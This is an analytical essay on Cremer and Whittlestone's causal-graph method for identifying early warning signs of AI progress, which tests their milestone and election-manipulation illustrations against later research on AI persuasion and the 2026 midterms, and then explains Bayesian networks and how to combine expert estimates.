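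The questions were about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Cremer asked, for example, what the experts believed deep learning would never be able to do, and whether they saw limitations that others seemed to miss. Cremer and Whittlestone then turned the answers into milestones. For instance, the complaint that networks must retrain from scratch to take in new information became the milestone "reinterpretation". Their list has 34 milestones, from object permanence (representing things as still existing when out of sight) to conscious perception. They kept the experts' terms and warned that some milestones may be the same thing under two names.

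Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, without a panel of experts, and they call the resulting graph "far from definitive". It gave them three candidate canaries:

| Canary | Meaning | Capabilities they think depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Variable binding and disentanglement | Separating an input into abstract parts and attaching symbols to them | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation, flexible memory |
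| Flexible memory | Storing knowledge in a form that the system can retrieve, reuse and update | Learning from changing data, continual learning, reinterpretation, coping with brittle environments, analogical reasoning |
| Positing unobservables | Using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention | Causal reasoning |

They explain the arrows around flexible memory in most detail. Raw input is too bulky to store, so a system needs compact representations before it can have a flexible memory. To revise an old interpretation, it must retrieve the old data and alter it. In a "brittle" environment, where rewards are unclear and come long after the actions that earned them, it must remember what it did. Drawing an analogy requires comparing something with a stored representation of something else.

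These arguments are plausible, but they are based on what each task seems to require rather than on experiments. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest checking them, for example by testing whether better memory structures improve performance in brittle environments.

The third canary, which was not on the 2020 list, has less support. Cremer and Whittlestone describe one chain that includes it, in which a system must be able to form abstract concepts before it can posit things it can't observe, and must be able to posit such things before it can reason about causes. This would make the third canary a step towards causal reasoning, but it doesn't explain why it should lead to many other capabilities.

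The scores also depend on how Cremer and Whittlestone grouped the milestones. Their list has separate entries for representation, variable binding and disentanglement, but their graph combines them into one node with the arrows of all three. If they had kept the entries separate, perhaps none would have had enough arrows to stand out. Flexible memory would lose an arrow if learning from changing data and continual learning turned out to be the same thing. An expert panel would have faced the same choices, but its members could have debated them.

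The graph's value as a warning also depends on whether its milestones are on the path to HLMI. Some of Cremer's more optimistic interviewees thought that deep learning could produce disentangled representations without new insights, or that intelligence didn't require them. If intelligence doesn't require them, HLMI could arrive by another route without the first canary giving a warning. Language models have since reached some of the other milestones, such as grammar, and their progress is one way to check the graph.

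### Manipulating elections

The 2021 election illustration is a plan for a study. Cremer and Whittlestone held no interviews for it and drew no graph.

Cremer and Whittlestone consider an event in which manipulating elections with algorithms becomes cheaper or more effective. When they wrote, researchers disputed whether such attempts had had much effect, so they ask what was limiting them. They suggest asking the people who do the manipulating, such as managers of online political campaigns, foreign consulting firms, and government bodies that run fake accounts, because these people know which technical obstacles still limit their influence on voters.

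One likely answer is that bots are bad at conversation. People often stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot, so it has little time to persuade them. In their example, Cremer and Whittlestone assume that the interviews confirm this. The next step is a workshop on what would make bots more convincing. It would include machine learning researchers who specialise in language, and experts in developmental linguistics and evolutionary biology, who know the order in which language skills usually develop.

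The participants would list the language milestones that bots have yet to reach and draw the arrows together. Cremer and Whittlestone prefer one joint graph to separate ones in this case because the question crosses several disciplines. A mediator would keep people within their own expertise, and the group would settle any remaining disagreements by majority vote. The group would then apply both tests. Cremer and Whittlestone give sentiment analysis, software that judges the attitude or emotion in a text, as an example of a possible canary. If it improved quickly, regulators could watch for more persuasive bots, or even restrict access to the research.

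Interviewing people who run fake accounts is a clever idea, but they may not want to talk, and those who agree have a reason to play down what they can already do. Former staff might be easier to recruit, though their knowledge would be out of date.

The graph would also cover only part of the path from AI to political harm. Its nodes are language skills, and it ends when manipulation becomes cheaper or more effective. Whether that changes elections depends on other factors, such as how platforms respond, whether voters grow suspicious and what legislators do. Nearly everything in Cremer and Whittlestone's two illustrations would fit inside one node of the five-factor example, AI capability. Neither illustration has nodes for public concern, industry influence or regulation. Their method allows such nodes, but they don't show a graph that includes them.

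### Has anyone run a full trial?

Neither illustration is a full trial, as Cremer and Whittlestone say, because the method's value comes from a group of experts deliberating. In 2020 they announced a full study of HLMI with a broader range of experts. Neither that study nor a full trial by anyone else seems to have appeared.

Some later work covers parts of the method. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers which milestones or evidence would considerably change their view, much as in the first step. Twenty-two of the transcripts contain an answer. Of the main indicators, coding ability came up most often, with eight mentions, and one participant wanted to see a program of 10,000 correct lines. These counts show what researchers are watching for, but a group would still need to map the dependencies between milestones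 to learn which one makes the others possible.

*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, treats much of this work as still to be done. It calls for models of the pathways from AI capabilities to outcomes, for technical, strategic, economic and political experts to help build them, and for early warning indicators.

Guides to risk management have also drawn on the HLMI graph. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other industries, recommends that AI companies try causal mapping, for instance to see how one dangerous capability contributes to another. It reports that Cremer and Whittlestone "found" that internal representations, memory and the handling of unobservable phenomena may be particularly crucial, but doesn't mention that the two had drawn the graph by themselves. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*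 (2024) illustrates causal mapping with "concept formation" and "flexible memory", two nodes from the same graph. Such uses can easily make two people's hypotheses look like an established result.

The 2023 review also describes causal mapping as relatively simple and not very time-consuming, while Cremer and Whittlestone warn that it may take as much work as a full research project. Both can be true, because a group can draw a causal map in an afternoon but may need years to find out whether one future technology depends on another.

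### Objections and replies

Cremer and Whittlestone discuss several objections to their method, including that a wrong graph could draw attention to the wrong area of research and waste money that other problems needed. They reply that the realistic alternative is to do nothing in advance or to rely on individual scholars' guesses, which they expect to be wrong more often than a structured group judgement. That expectation is reasonable, but they offer no test of it. The 2009 workshop also shows that experts in a group can go on promoting their own research.

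They add that missing a real warning is worse than watching a harmless area, so the threshold for calling something a canary should be low. This depends on what the warning leads to. A false alarm does little harm if a government only reads more papers about sentiment analysis, but much more if it restricts the research. A low threshold also undermines the method's purpose, which is to narrow down what to watch. If half of the 34 milestones became canaries, the graph would have done little to narrow the list.

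Another objection is that mapping the way to advanced AI could speed up its development, because a list of the capabilities that make others possible is also a list of promising research projects. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge this risk and call for caution, but they think the benefits of discussing AI's effects in advance are likely to outweigh it. The risk is plausible, since Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed nearly the same kind of graph a year earlier because they thought it could help researchers build human-level AI, and they saw "little downside". Cremer and Whittlestone don't estimate the benefit or the risk, so their reply rests on a judgement about which is larger. That judgement is easier to accept for the election graph, which is about a specific harm, than for the HLMI graph, whose milestones are general research goals.

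The remaining objection is that a canary may leave no time to act. The method assumes a delay between the canary and the milestones that follow, but one breakthrough could set off the rest within months. Cremer and Whittlestone concede this and suggest that future graphs should include estimates of how long each step will take. This gap is serious because they said in 2020 they were particularly interested in canaries for fast or discontinuous progress, where the delay is likely to be shortest.

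Even a timely warning may not lead to action. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that policy has not changed dramatically in response to any single capability milestone. It advises decision makers to track indicators as part of a continuing assessment rather than treat them as trip wires that automatically trigger a response. A canary fits that advice if it starts a public discussion, as Cremer and Whittlestone intend.

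## Have the predicted warning signs proved right?

Even without a full trial, we can compare Cremer and Whittlestone's two illustrations with events. Both are more than five years old, and a lot has happened since in the areas they cover.

### What would be a fair test?

Neither illustration gave dates, so neither can fairly be faulted because something came early or late. The HLMI graph shows some milestones as depending on others. In 2020, Cremer and Whittlestone explained that an arrow means progress on one milestone makes progress on the next more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

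The strongest evidence against an arrow is therefore a milestone reached before the one it supposedly depends on. Even that refutes the arrow only if the arrow means "is necessary for". A long gap between two milestones is weak evidence either way, and milestones that don't depend on each other can come in any order. For example, language models mastered grammar before they could do difficult mathematics, but that order doesn't support the graph, because Cremer and Whittlestone describe both as depending on the same canary, not on each other.

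The election case has no graph, so only its chain of reasoning can be tested: better language skills would make bots harder to detect, people would talk to them for longer, and manipulating elections would become cheaper or more effective.

### Five milestones on the way to HLMI

| Milestone | What it was said to depend on | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Variable binding and disentanglement | Reached |
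| Mathematical reasoning | Variable binding and disentanglement | Reached, at least for competition problems |
| Flexible memory | Variable binding and disentanglement | Partly reached |
| Continual learning | Flexible memory | Depends on the definition |
| Causal reasoning | Positing unobservables | Unsettled |

The warning sign about grammar is easy to judge. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a sceptical review of AI's effect on elections, note that people often can't distinguish AI-generated text from human writing. In mathematics, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced in July 2025 that an AI system had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and later systems have gone further.

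It is less clear whether the warning sign for memory has appeared. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes a feature that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2024 and that most of its competitors copied. It stores information about a user, such as their job, preferences and earlier chats, and brings it into later conversations. This information is mostly about one person, whereas Cremer and Whittlestone's experts meant something broader, knowledge that a system can reuse in new environments and tasks.

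Whether these notes count as continual learning depends on whether the learning has to happen inside the neural network. The notes are stored outside it, so a chatbot can use them without the network changing. The 2020 definition, "the ability to learn continuously as new data is acquired", fits both a system that keeps notes and one that retrains itself every night.

Causal reasoning has a similar problem. It is defined as detecting causal relations in data and generalising from them, but a model trained on many statements that smoking causes cancer can answer a question about smoking without detecting anything in data. A convincing test would use unfamiliar data and a pass mark set in advance.

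The order of events mostly fits the graph, but the arrows from flexible memory to reinterpretation and analogical reasoning are doubtful. Chatbots could do both within a single conversation before they had any memory of earlier conversations. Unless the text of the current conversation counts as flexible memory, the supposed effects came before the cause.

### Did variable binding come first?

The canary at the top of the graph is hard to date because it concerns what happens inside a system. Feng and Steinhardt looked for part of it in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). A model that reads about a green square and a blue circle has to track which colour goes with which shape. They found that models do this by attaching matching internal markers (lists of numbers) to each thing and its attribute. When they altered the markers, the model assigned the attributes to different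 things. Every sufficiently large model in the two families they studied used this mechanism.

This suggests that ordinary training on text produced binding once the models were big enough, without developers having to invent a separate component for it. The more optimistic of Cremer's interviewees appear to have been right, at least about binding.

The finding doesn't show that binding came before grammar. Researchers would have to test the same model at many points during training to see which appeared first. The finding also covers only one of the abilities that Cremer and Whittlestone combined in a single node. The arrows from binding may well be correct, but binding was not much use as a warning, because researchers identified the mechanism in models that could already write fluent prose.

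### Can people still spot the bots?

Readers can no longer identify a bot by its bad writing. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an operation that OpenAI had reported earlier that month. Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some of them. The text was good enough to fool editors, although the operation involved articles rather than conversations, and OpenAI eventually caught it.

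By contrast, a Texan programmer interviewed for KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) remembered only thinking that the AI video ads he saw that year were obviously fake.

The best evidence on conversations comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which AI systems and people tried to change strangers' minds by text. The strangers were not told which they were talking to and could leave after two exchanges. They stayed for about 6.5 exchanges on average with the AI, compared with 4.7 with champion debaters who had received extra coaching. Low retention was the bottleneck in the 2021 illustration, and it is no longer one in this setting. However, the participants were paid, unlike voters contacted by a bot.

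The same experiments cast doubt on the original reason for the bottleneck. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, people rated it 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale, but it was less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research that found labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Passing for human may matter less than Cremer and Whittlestone assumed.

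### How persuasive is AI in experiments?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted opinions by almost 12 percentage points. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

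The June 2026 paper tested AI against people who are good at persuasion. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people, whom the AI systems or human opponents tried to persuade. In the three experiments on political opinions, the results were as follows, in percentage points of agreement compared with a chat about a neutral topic:

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
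| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best of 1,154 workers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. No individual persuader beat the AI average by more than chance could explain.

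The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote, which was 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

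Sentiment analysis, which Cremer and Whittlestone gave only as an example of a canary for elections, would probably have been the wrong thing for a regulator to watch. In the 2025 experiments, tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point to persuasion on average. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which depend on understanding the listener, did worse than the simple instruction.

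Size would have been a better indicator, but an incomplete one. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that ten times more computing power in training adds about 1.6 points of persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9 by using a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. This made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so anyone watching only the largest models would miss this kind of gain.

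### From opinions to actions

None of these experiments measured whether people changed their votes as well as their opinions, but some measured smaller actions. In the last of the June 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with about 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI conversations increased the share of people signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points.

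The petition study also found no evidence that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour are correlated. If that holds more widely, a graph should give persuasive AI a separate arrow to behaviour, rather than a single path that runs through changed opinions. The large opinion shifts above would then be a poor guide to the strength of that arrow.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations.

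### Have AI campaigns changed election results?

Simon and Altay looked at the elections of 2023 and 2024, when nearly half of the world's population could vote. They conclude that the predicted disruption didn't happen and that AI mattered much less than familiar causes, such as politicians' willingness to lie. This is roughly what they had expected, since they had published a sceptical paper in 2023.

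Spending on AI-generated advertisements rose from about 50,000 dollars in 2024 to more than 187 million before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. KPBS reports that over 90 per cent of this spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In Michigan, the Republican Mike Rogers released an advertisement showing his opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, hiding in a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians, but El-Sayed won. The Democrats won nationally by a wide margin, much as many polls had predicted.

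Foreign operations don't seem to have done any better. The analysis firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from one another. The Russian operation Doppelgänger produced more than 150,000 posts on X, but it targeted Israeli and French audiences as well as American ones. CNA cites reports that there was no sign of hacked voting systems or altered vote counts.

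These results are weaker evidence than the headlines suggest, because nobody assigned the AI advertisements to districts at random. A candidate who lost after running them might have lost by more without them.

The midterms also tested something different from the 2021 illustration, because most of the money went on videos, whereas Cremer and Whittlestone were concerned with bots that hold conversations. The experiments found the largest effects in conversations. Campaigns and covert operations reportedly now use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, but the spending figures don't show whether those work.

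### What the chain left out

The gap between strong persuasion in experiments and no obvious effect on elections is what one would expect if the chain was missing some nodes. At least four seem important:

- **Reach.** A bot has to get to voters before it can persuade them. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher quoted by CNA, calls this the first hurdle and expects most small operations to fail at it, unless an influencer or politician shares their content.
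- **Attention.** The June 2026 conversations on political issues lasted a median of 14 minutes. People may not give that much time to a political argument unless somebody pays them.
- **Competing messages.** The 2024 American election cycle cost more than 15 billion dollars in total, so 187 million is a small part of what voters hear. If both sides have equally persuasive AI, their efforts may largely cancel out.
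- **Partisanship.** Many people form party loyalties early in life and judge new information through them. The experiments mostly asked about policies, on which opinions are probably easier to shift than on candidates.

Reach and attention multiply the effect of language ability rather than adding to it. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that a campaign gets 2 per cent of voters to hold one conversation with a bot, and one in ten of them switches sides. That changes 0.2 per cent of votes. If the conversations happen ten months before the election and the effect fades to about a seventh, as it did in the experiment, the figure is about 0.03 per cent. Making the bot twice as persuasive would raise that only to about 0.06 per cent. A graph with a plus arrow from each factor to changed votes wouldn't show this, because it would imply that a persuasive bot with no audience still has some effect.

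In Cremer and Whittlestone's terms, the bottleneck has moved from language to access to voters, because bots that once wrote badly can now produce good text easily. Participants in the kind of language workshop the two researchers planned would have had no reason to include voter access.

The 2021 illustration didn't consider that voters may go to the AI themselves, which would avoid the problem of reach. Metaxa and Engler report that 13 per cent of eligible British voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 election. In an American poll in February 2026, 39 per cent of voters said they were likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections. The companies that decide how chatbots answer would have most of this influence, rather than people running fake accounts.

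Simon and Altay have a more general reason for doubting that AI will change election results. They cite a review of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, which found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Nine further experiments on personal contact by the same researchers also found an average effect of zero.

Field experiments find that personal contact has almost no effect on votes in general elections. These experiments took place before conversational AI, but they are probably still relevant to it. In the June 2026 study, human canvassers shifted opinions by 6.9 points in an online chat, and AI was only about twice as effective. Whatever weakens human persuasion between an online chat and a vote probably weakens AI persuasion too. The comparison is rough, since the chats were about British policies and the field experiments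 were about American candidates. Still, it suggests that a large effect in an experiment is weak evidence of a large effect on an election.

### Delayed or hidden effects

Defenders of the original worry can reply that the effects are real but delayed or hard to see. Covert operations are sometimes discovered long afterwards or not at all. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted by CNA, says such operations often try to change perceptions over years rather than win a single vote. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told KPBS that AI advertisements will be as good as any others by 2028.

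Waiting also won't solve the problem of measuring how chatbots affect voting, because their answers change from week to week and from user to user, and many disappear when the user closes the page. Metaxa and Engler point out that researchers can't go back and collect past answers to study their effect on voting. They propose asking chatbots the same questions every week and saving the answers. In September 2025, while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication, their own project of this kind recorded a possible rise in one model's refusals to answer questions about abortion. Records like these would show what chatbots told people, but not whether those answers changed their votes.

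The harm may not show up in election results. Saifuddin thinks the larger threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions, partly because the existence of fakes lets people dismiss real evidence as fake. This loss of trust would need its own node in the graph and its own measurements, such as responses to a survey question repeated every year.

These replies are reasonable, but someone could use them together to excuse any result. Someone who believes that AI persuasion will change elections should be able to say what would change their mind. A good test would be a field experiment that offers AI conversations to randomly chosen voters, then checks their turnout and reported vote. If several large experiments like this found effects near zero, it would be hard to keep blaming delay.

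### What one retrospective can show

The comparison reveals faults that a later study could fix. The milestones need pass marks so that people can agree on whether a system has reached them, and the arrows need a fixed meaning so that the order of events can count against them. In both illustrations, the researchers pictured separate skills arriving one after another, but large language models acquired many of them at once. This weakens the case for watching a single skill, because a canary gives little warning if it arrives at the same time as everything it was meant to signal.

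The comparison can't provide an accuracy rate. Only two people drew the HLMI graph, so its mistakes aren't evidence about what a panel of experts would have drawn. The comparison covers only five of the 34 milestones, and a different five might have made the graph look better or worse. Anyone scoring it today also knows how language models turned out, which makes it tempting to interpret vague definitions to fit what happened.

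There is also nothing to compare the graph with. If a plain list of milestones, written by the same two people in 2020, would have been just as useful to a government, the arrows added nothing. A proper test would need both a graph and a list, written in advance, with dates or probabilities so that someone could score them.

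## How are probabilities attached to a graph?

Scoring a graph's predictions requires probabilities. The usual way to add them to an acyclic graph is to make it a Bayesian network, which gives each node a probability for every combination of its direct causes' states, or a single probability if it has no causes. A computer can then calculate any other probability in the graph.

### A worked example

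The five-factor example contains loops, so only part of it can become a Bayesian network. Take the path A → I → R, from AI capability through serious incidents to regulation, with public concern folded into the last arrow. Each node is now a yes-or-no event over the next five years: AI becomes much more capable, a serious incident happens, and strict regulation is in force by the end. The numbers are invented:

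- AI becomes much more capable with probability 0.6.
- A serious incident has probability 0.5 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't.
- Strict regulation has probability 0.7 after an incident and 0.2 without one.

The product rule joins these numbers. The probability of a complete outcome is the product of each node's probability given its direct causes:

P(A, I, R) = P(A) × P(I | A) × P(R | I)

The vertical bar means "given". There are eight possible outcomes:

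| More capable AI? | Incident? | Strict regulation? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.210 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.090 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.060 |
| yes | no | no | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.240 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.028 |
| no | yes | no | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.012 |
| no | no | yes | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.072 |
| no | no | no | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288 |

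Adding the four rows with an incident gives P(I) = 0.34. Adding the four rows with strict regulation gives P(R) = 0.37. For a short chain, calculating one step at a time is quicker: P(I) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, and P(R) = 0.34 × 0.7 + 0.66 × 0.2 = 0.37.

Using the product rule means assuming that variables with no arrow between them don't directly affect each other. Here no arrow runs directly from capability to regulation, so once we know whether an incident happened, also knowing capability doesn't change the probability of regulation. In the full example that is false, because capability also affects regulation through the industry's influence.

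### Seeing and doing

Suppose a researcher learns only that regulation is strict. The outcomes with strict regulation have a total probability of 0.37, and those with both strict regulation and more capable AI have a total probability of 0.27. The probability of more capable AI therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.27 ÷ 0.37, or about 0.73. Strict regulation is evidence of an incident, which is in turn evidence of more capable AI, even though regulation doesn't cause capability in this graph.

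Now suppose a new government imposes strict regulation whether or not there has been an incident. The rules are no longer evidence of an incident, so the probability of more capable AI stays at 0.6. To calculate this, we delete the arrow into regulation, set regulation to "yes" and leave everything else unchanged. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) gives the standard example of a garden sprinkler. If we see that it is on, we can infer that the season is probably dry, but if we turn it on ourselves, we learn nothing about the season.

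People who monitor AI for warning signs need the first calculation, and people who choose policies need the second. A government that confused them might conclude that passing a law makes AI more capable. The 0.6 stays unchanged partly because we dropped the arrow by which regulation limits capability, to avoid a loop, so it isn't evidence that regulation has no effect on capability.

### The cost of asking

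A yes-or-no node with k yes-or-no causes needs 2<sup>k</sup> probabilities. Regulation in the five-factor example has two direct causes, public concern and industry influence, so it needs four. A node with five causes would need 32, and one with ten would need 1,024. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) gives a general formula that also covers nodes with more than two states. The number of probabilities is the product of the number of states of each cause, multiplied by one less than the node's own number of states.

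Experts get tired long before answering 1,024 questions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a model of ransomware attacks with ten factors, which experts had to estimate at each of five levels of AI capability. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, give a range and a written reason for each, and go through at least two rounds of questions. The work took weeks or months.

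Part of this effort comes from questioning experts carefully. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them, and the organisers combine the results. For each question, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. These steps are meant to reduce overconfidence, but experts still have to answer just as many questions.

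The noisy-OR shortcut does. It needs one number per cause, the probability that this cause would produce the effect by itself. The effect then fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

The formula has one bracket for each cause present. If an incident alone would bring strict regulation with probability 0.6, and an international treaty alone with probability 0.5, the two together would bring it with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

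Effects can also have causes that nobody put in the graph, so it makes sense to ask for the probability of the effect when none of the listed causes is present. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, tried this on a network of about 30 nodes that he built with a plant pathologist to diagnose root disorders in apple trees. The pathologist put the probability of late-season growth at 0.1 with no listed cause, 0.6 after a warm autumn and 0.8 after late pruning. A warm autumn therefore multiplies the probability of no growth by 4/9, from 0.9 to 0.4, and late pruning multiplies it by 2/9, from 0.9 to 0.2. With both, the probability of no growth is 0.9 × 4/9 × 2/9, or about 0.09, so the probability of growth is 0.91, compared with the pathologist's direct estimate of 0.9. For another node, calculating the combinations this way replaced 18 probabilities with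 five, and no result differed from the pathologist's own figure by more than 0.15.

These results are good, but they come from one expert on one subject. The noisy-OR assumes that each cause can produce the effect alone and that no cause changes how well another one works. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* warns that causes seldom act so independently in the networks it deals with, and political causes seem especially unlikely to. Industry influence makes strict regulation less likely, but adding a cause to a noisy-OR can never lower the probability of the effect. An incident may also lead to a law only if the government has the votes to pass one, in which case neither cause can produce the law alone.

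Murray and colleagues set the probability for unlisted causes to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that it matters. In their model of cyberattacks, any attack method that nobody listed therefore counts as impossible, which makes the estimate of risk too low.

### Combining the experts' numbers

Experts who agree on every arrow will still give different probabilities. The simplest way to combine their estimates is to average them with equal weights. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, often called the classical model, that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions.

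The organisers choose questions from the experts' field whose answers they know or will soon know. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. With 20 questions, about one answer should fall below the range and one above it, and the other 18 should fall inside it, nine on each side of the median. The closer an expert comes to this pattern, the higher their calibration score. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because a very wide range will almost always contain the true value. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

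Testing experts seems worthwhile, because many do badly. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that in 33 applications of the method, fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Showing that the weights improve the combined answer is harder. In an early comparison, the weighted combination beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the method's own scoring formula and the same questions that had set the weights.

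Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, dealt with half of this criticism. They collected 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions, set the experts' weights using about 80 per cent of each study's questions, and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. The weighted combinations scored better than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. The scores still came from the method's own formula, though, and the gain came from narrower ranges, while the equally weighted combinations were slightly better calibrated.

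In a separate comparison, Cooke and colleagues measured plain forecasting error. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as the best weighted method, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining their full distributions, which requires no test questions. Averaging the ends of the ranges is a poor way to combine them. If one expert says 0 to 1 and another says 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which is just as narrow and which both experts think is wrong.

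Suitable test questions about AI and politics are scarce. Organisers could ask how many AI bills a parliament will pass in the next six months, but someone who answers that well may have no special insight into how that parliament would react to a disaster.

The organisers must also choose when to average. They can average the experts' inputs and run one network, or run a separate network for each expert and average the final answers, two approaches that Farr, Ruggeri and Mengersen (2018), in *Prior and Posterior Linear Pooling for Combining Expert Opinions*, compare. Suppose two experts accept all the numbers in the worked example except two:

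| | Incident if AI is more capable | Strict regulation after an incident | Resulting P(R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| Expert 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average of the inputs | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.37 |

Averaging the two final answers gives 0.41, while averaging the inputs first gives 0.37. The first figure is higher because the network multiplies its inputs and Expert 1 gave high numbers for both. If the experts swapped their figures for regulation after an incident, averaging the inputs would still give 0.37, but the average of the final answers would fall to 0.33.

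Averaging the final answers makes sense when each expert's numbers form one coherent view. Murray and colleagues do something similar in their simulations by drawing all the inputs for a run from a single expert. Averaging the inputs seems better for a collaborative graph whose contributors know different things, because it can give more weight to the engineers' figures on incidents and to the political scientists' on regulation.

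The type of average matters most when the experts disagree widely. If nine experts put a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and one puts it at 50 per cent, the ordinary average is about 5 per cent and the geometric average is about 0.2 per cent. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that "means are misleading" for AI risk because the conditional probabilities involved are uncertain by orders of magnitude. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* shows that geometric averaging, unlike ordinary averaging, has the practical advantage of giving the same result whether one combines the experts' views before or after updating them with new data. However, it nearly ignores the one worried expert, who may be right.

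### Which numbers matter?

Sensitivity analysis means changing an input and seeing how far the answer moves. Raising each input of the worked example by 0.2, one at a time, has these effects on the probability of strict regulation, which starts at 0.37:

| Input | Change | New P(R) |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI | 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.41 |
| Incident if AI is more capable | 0.5 → 0.7 | 0.43 |
| Incident if AI is not more capable | 0.1 → 0.3 | 0.41 |
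| Strict regulation after an incident | 0.7 → 0.9 | 0.44 |
| Strict regulation without an incident | 0.2 → 0.4 | 0.50 |

The most important input is the chance of strict regulation if no incident happens, because that is the more likely case. A group that spent its whole meeting discussing incidents would have overlooked this input.

Henrion explains why the effect of capability is so small. The probability of an incident is 0.4 higher with more capable AI than without it, and the probability of strict regulation is 0.5 higher after an incident than without one. Multiplying these differences gives the effect of the first node on the last, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so an error of 0.2 in P(A) shifts P(R) by only 0.04. Such errors shrink with each uncertain step along the arrows.

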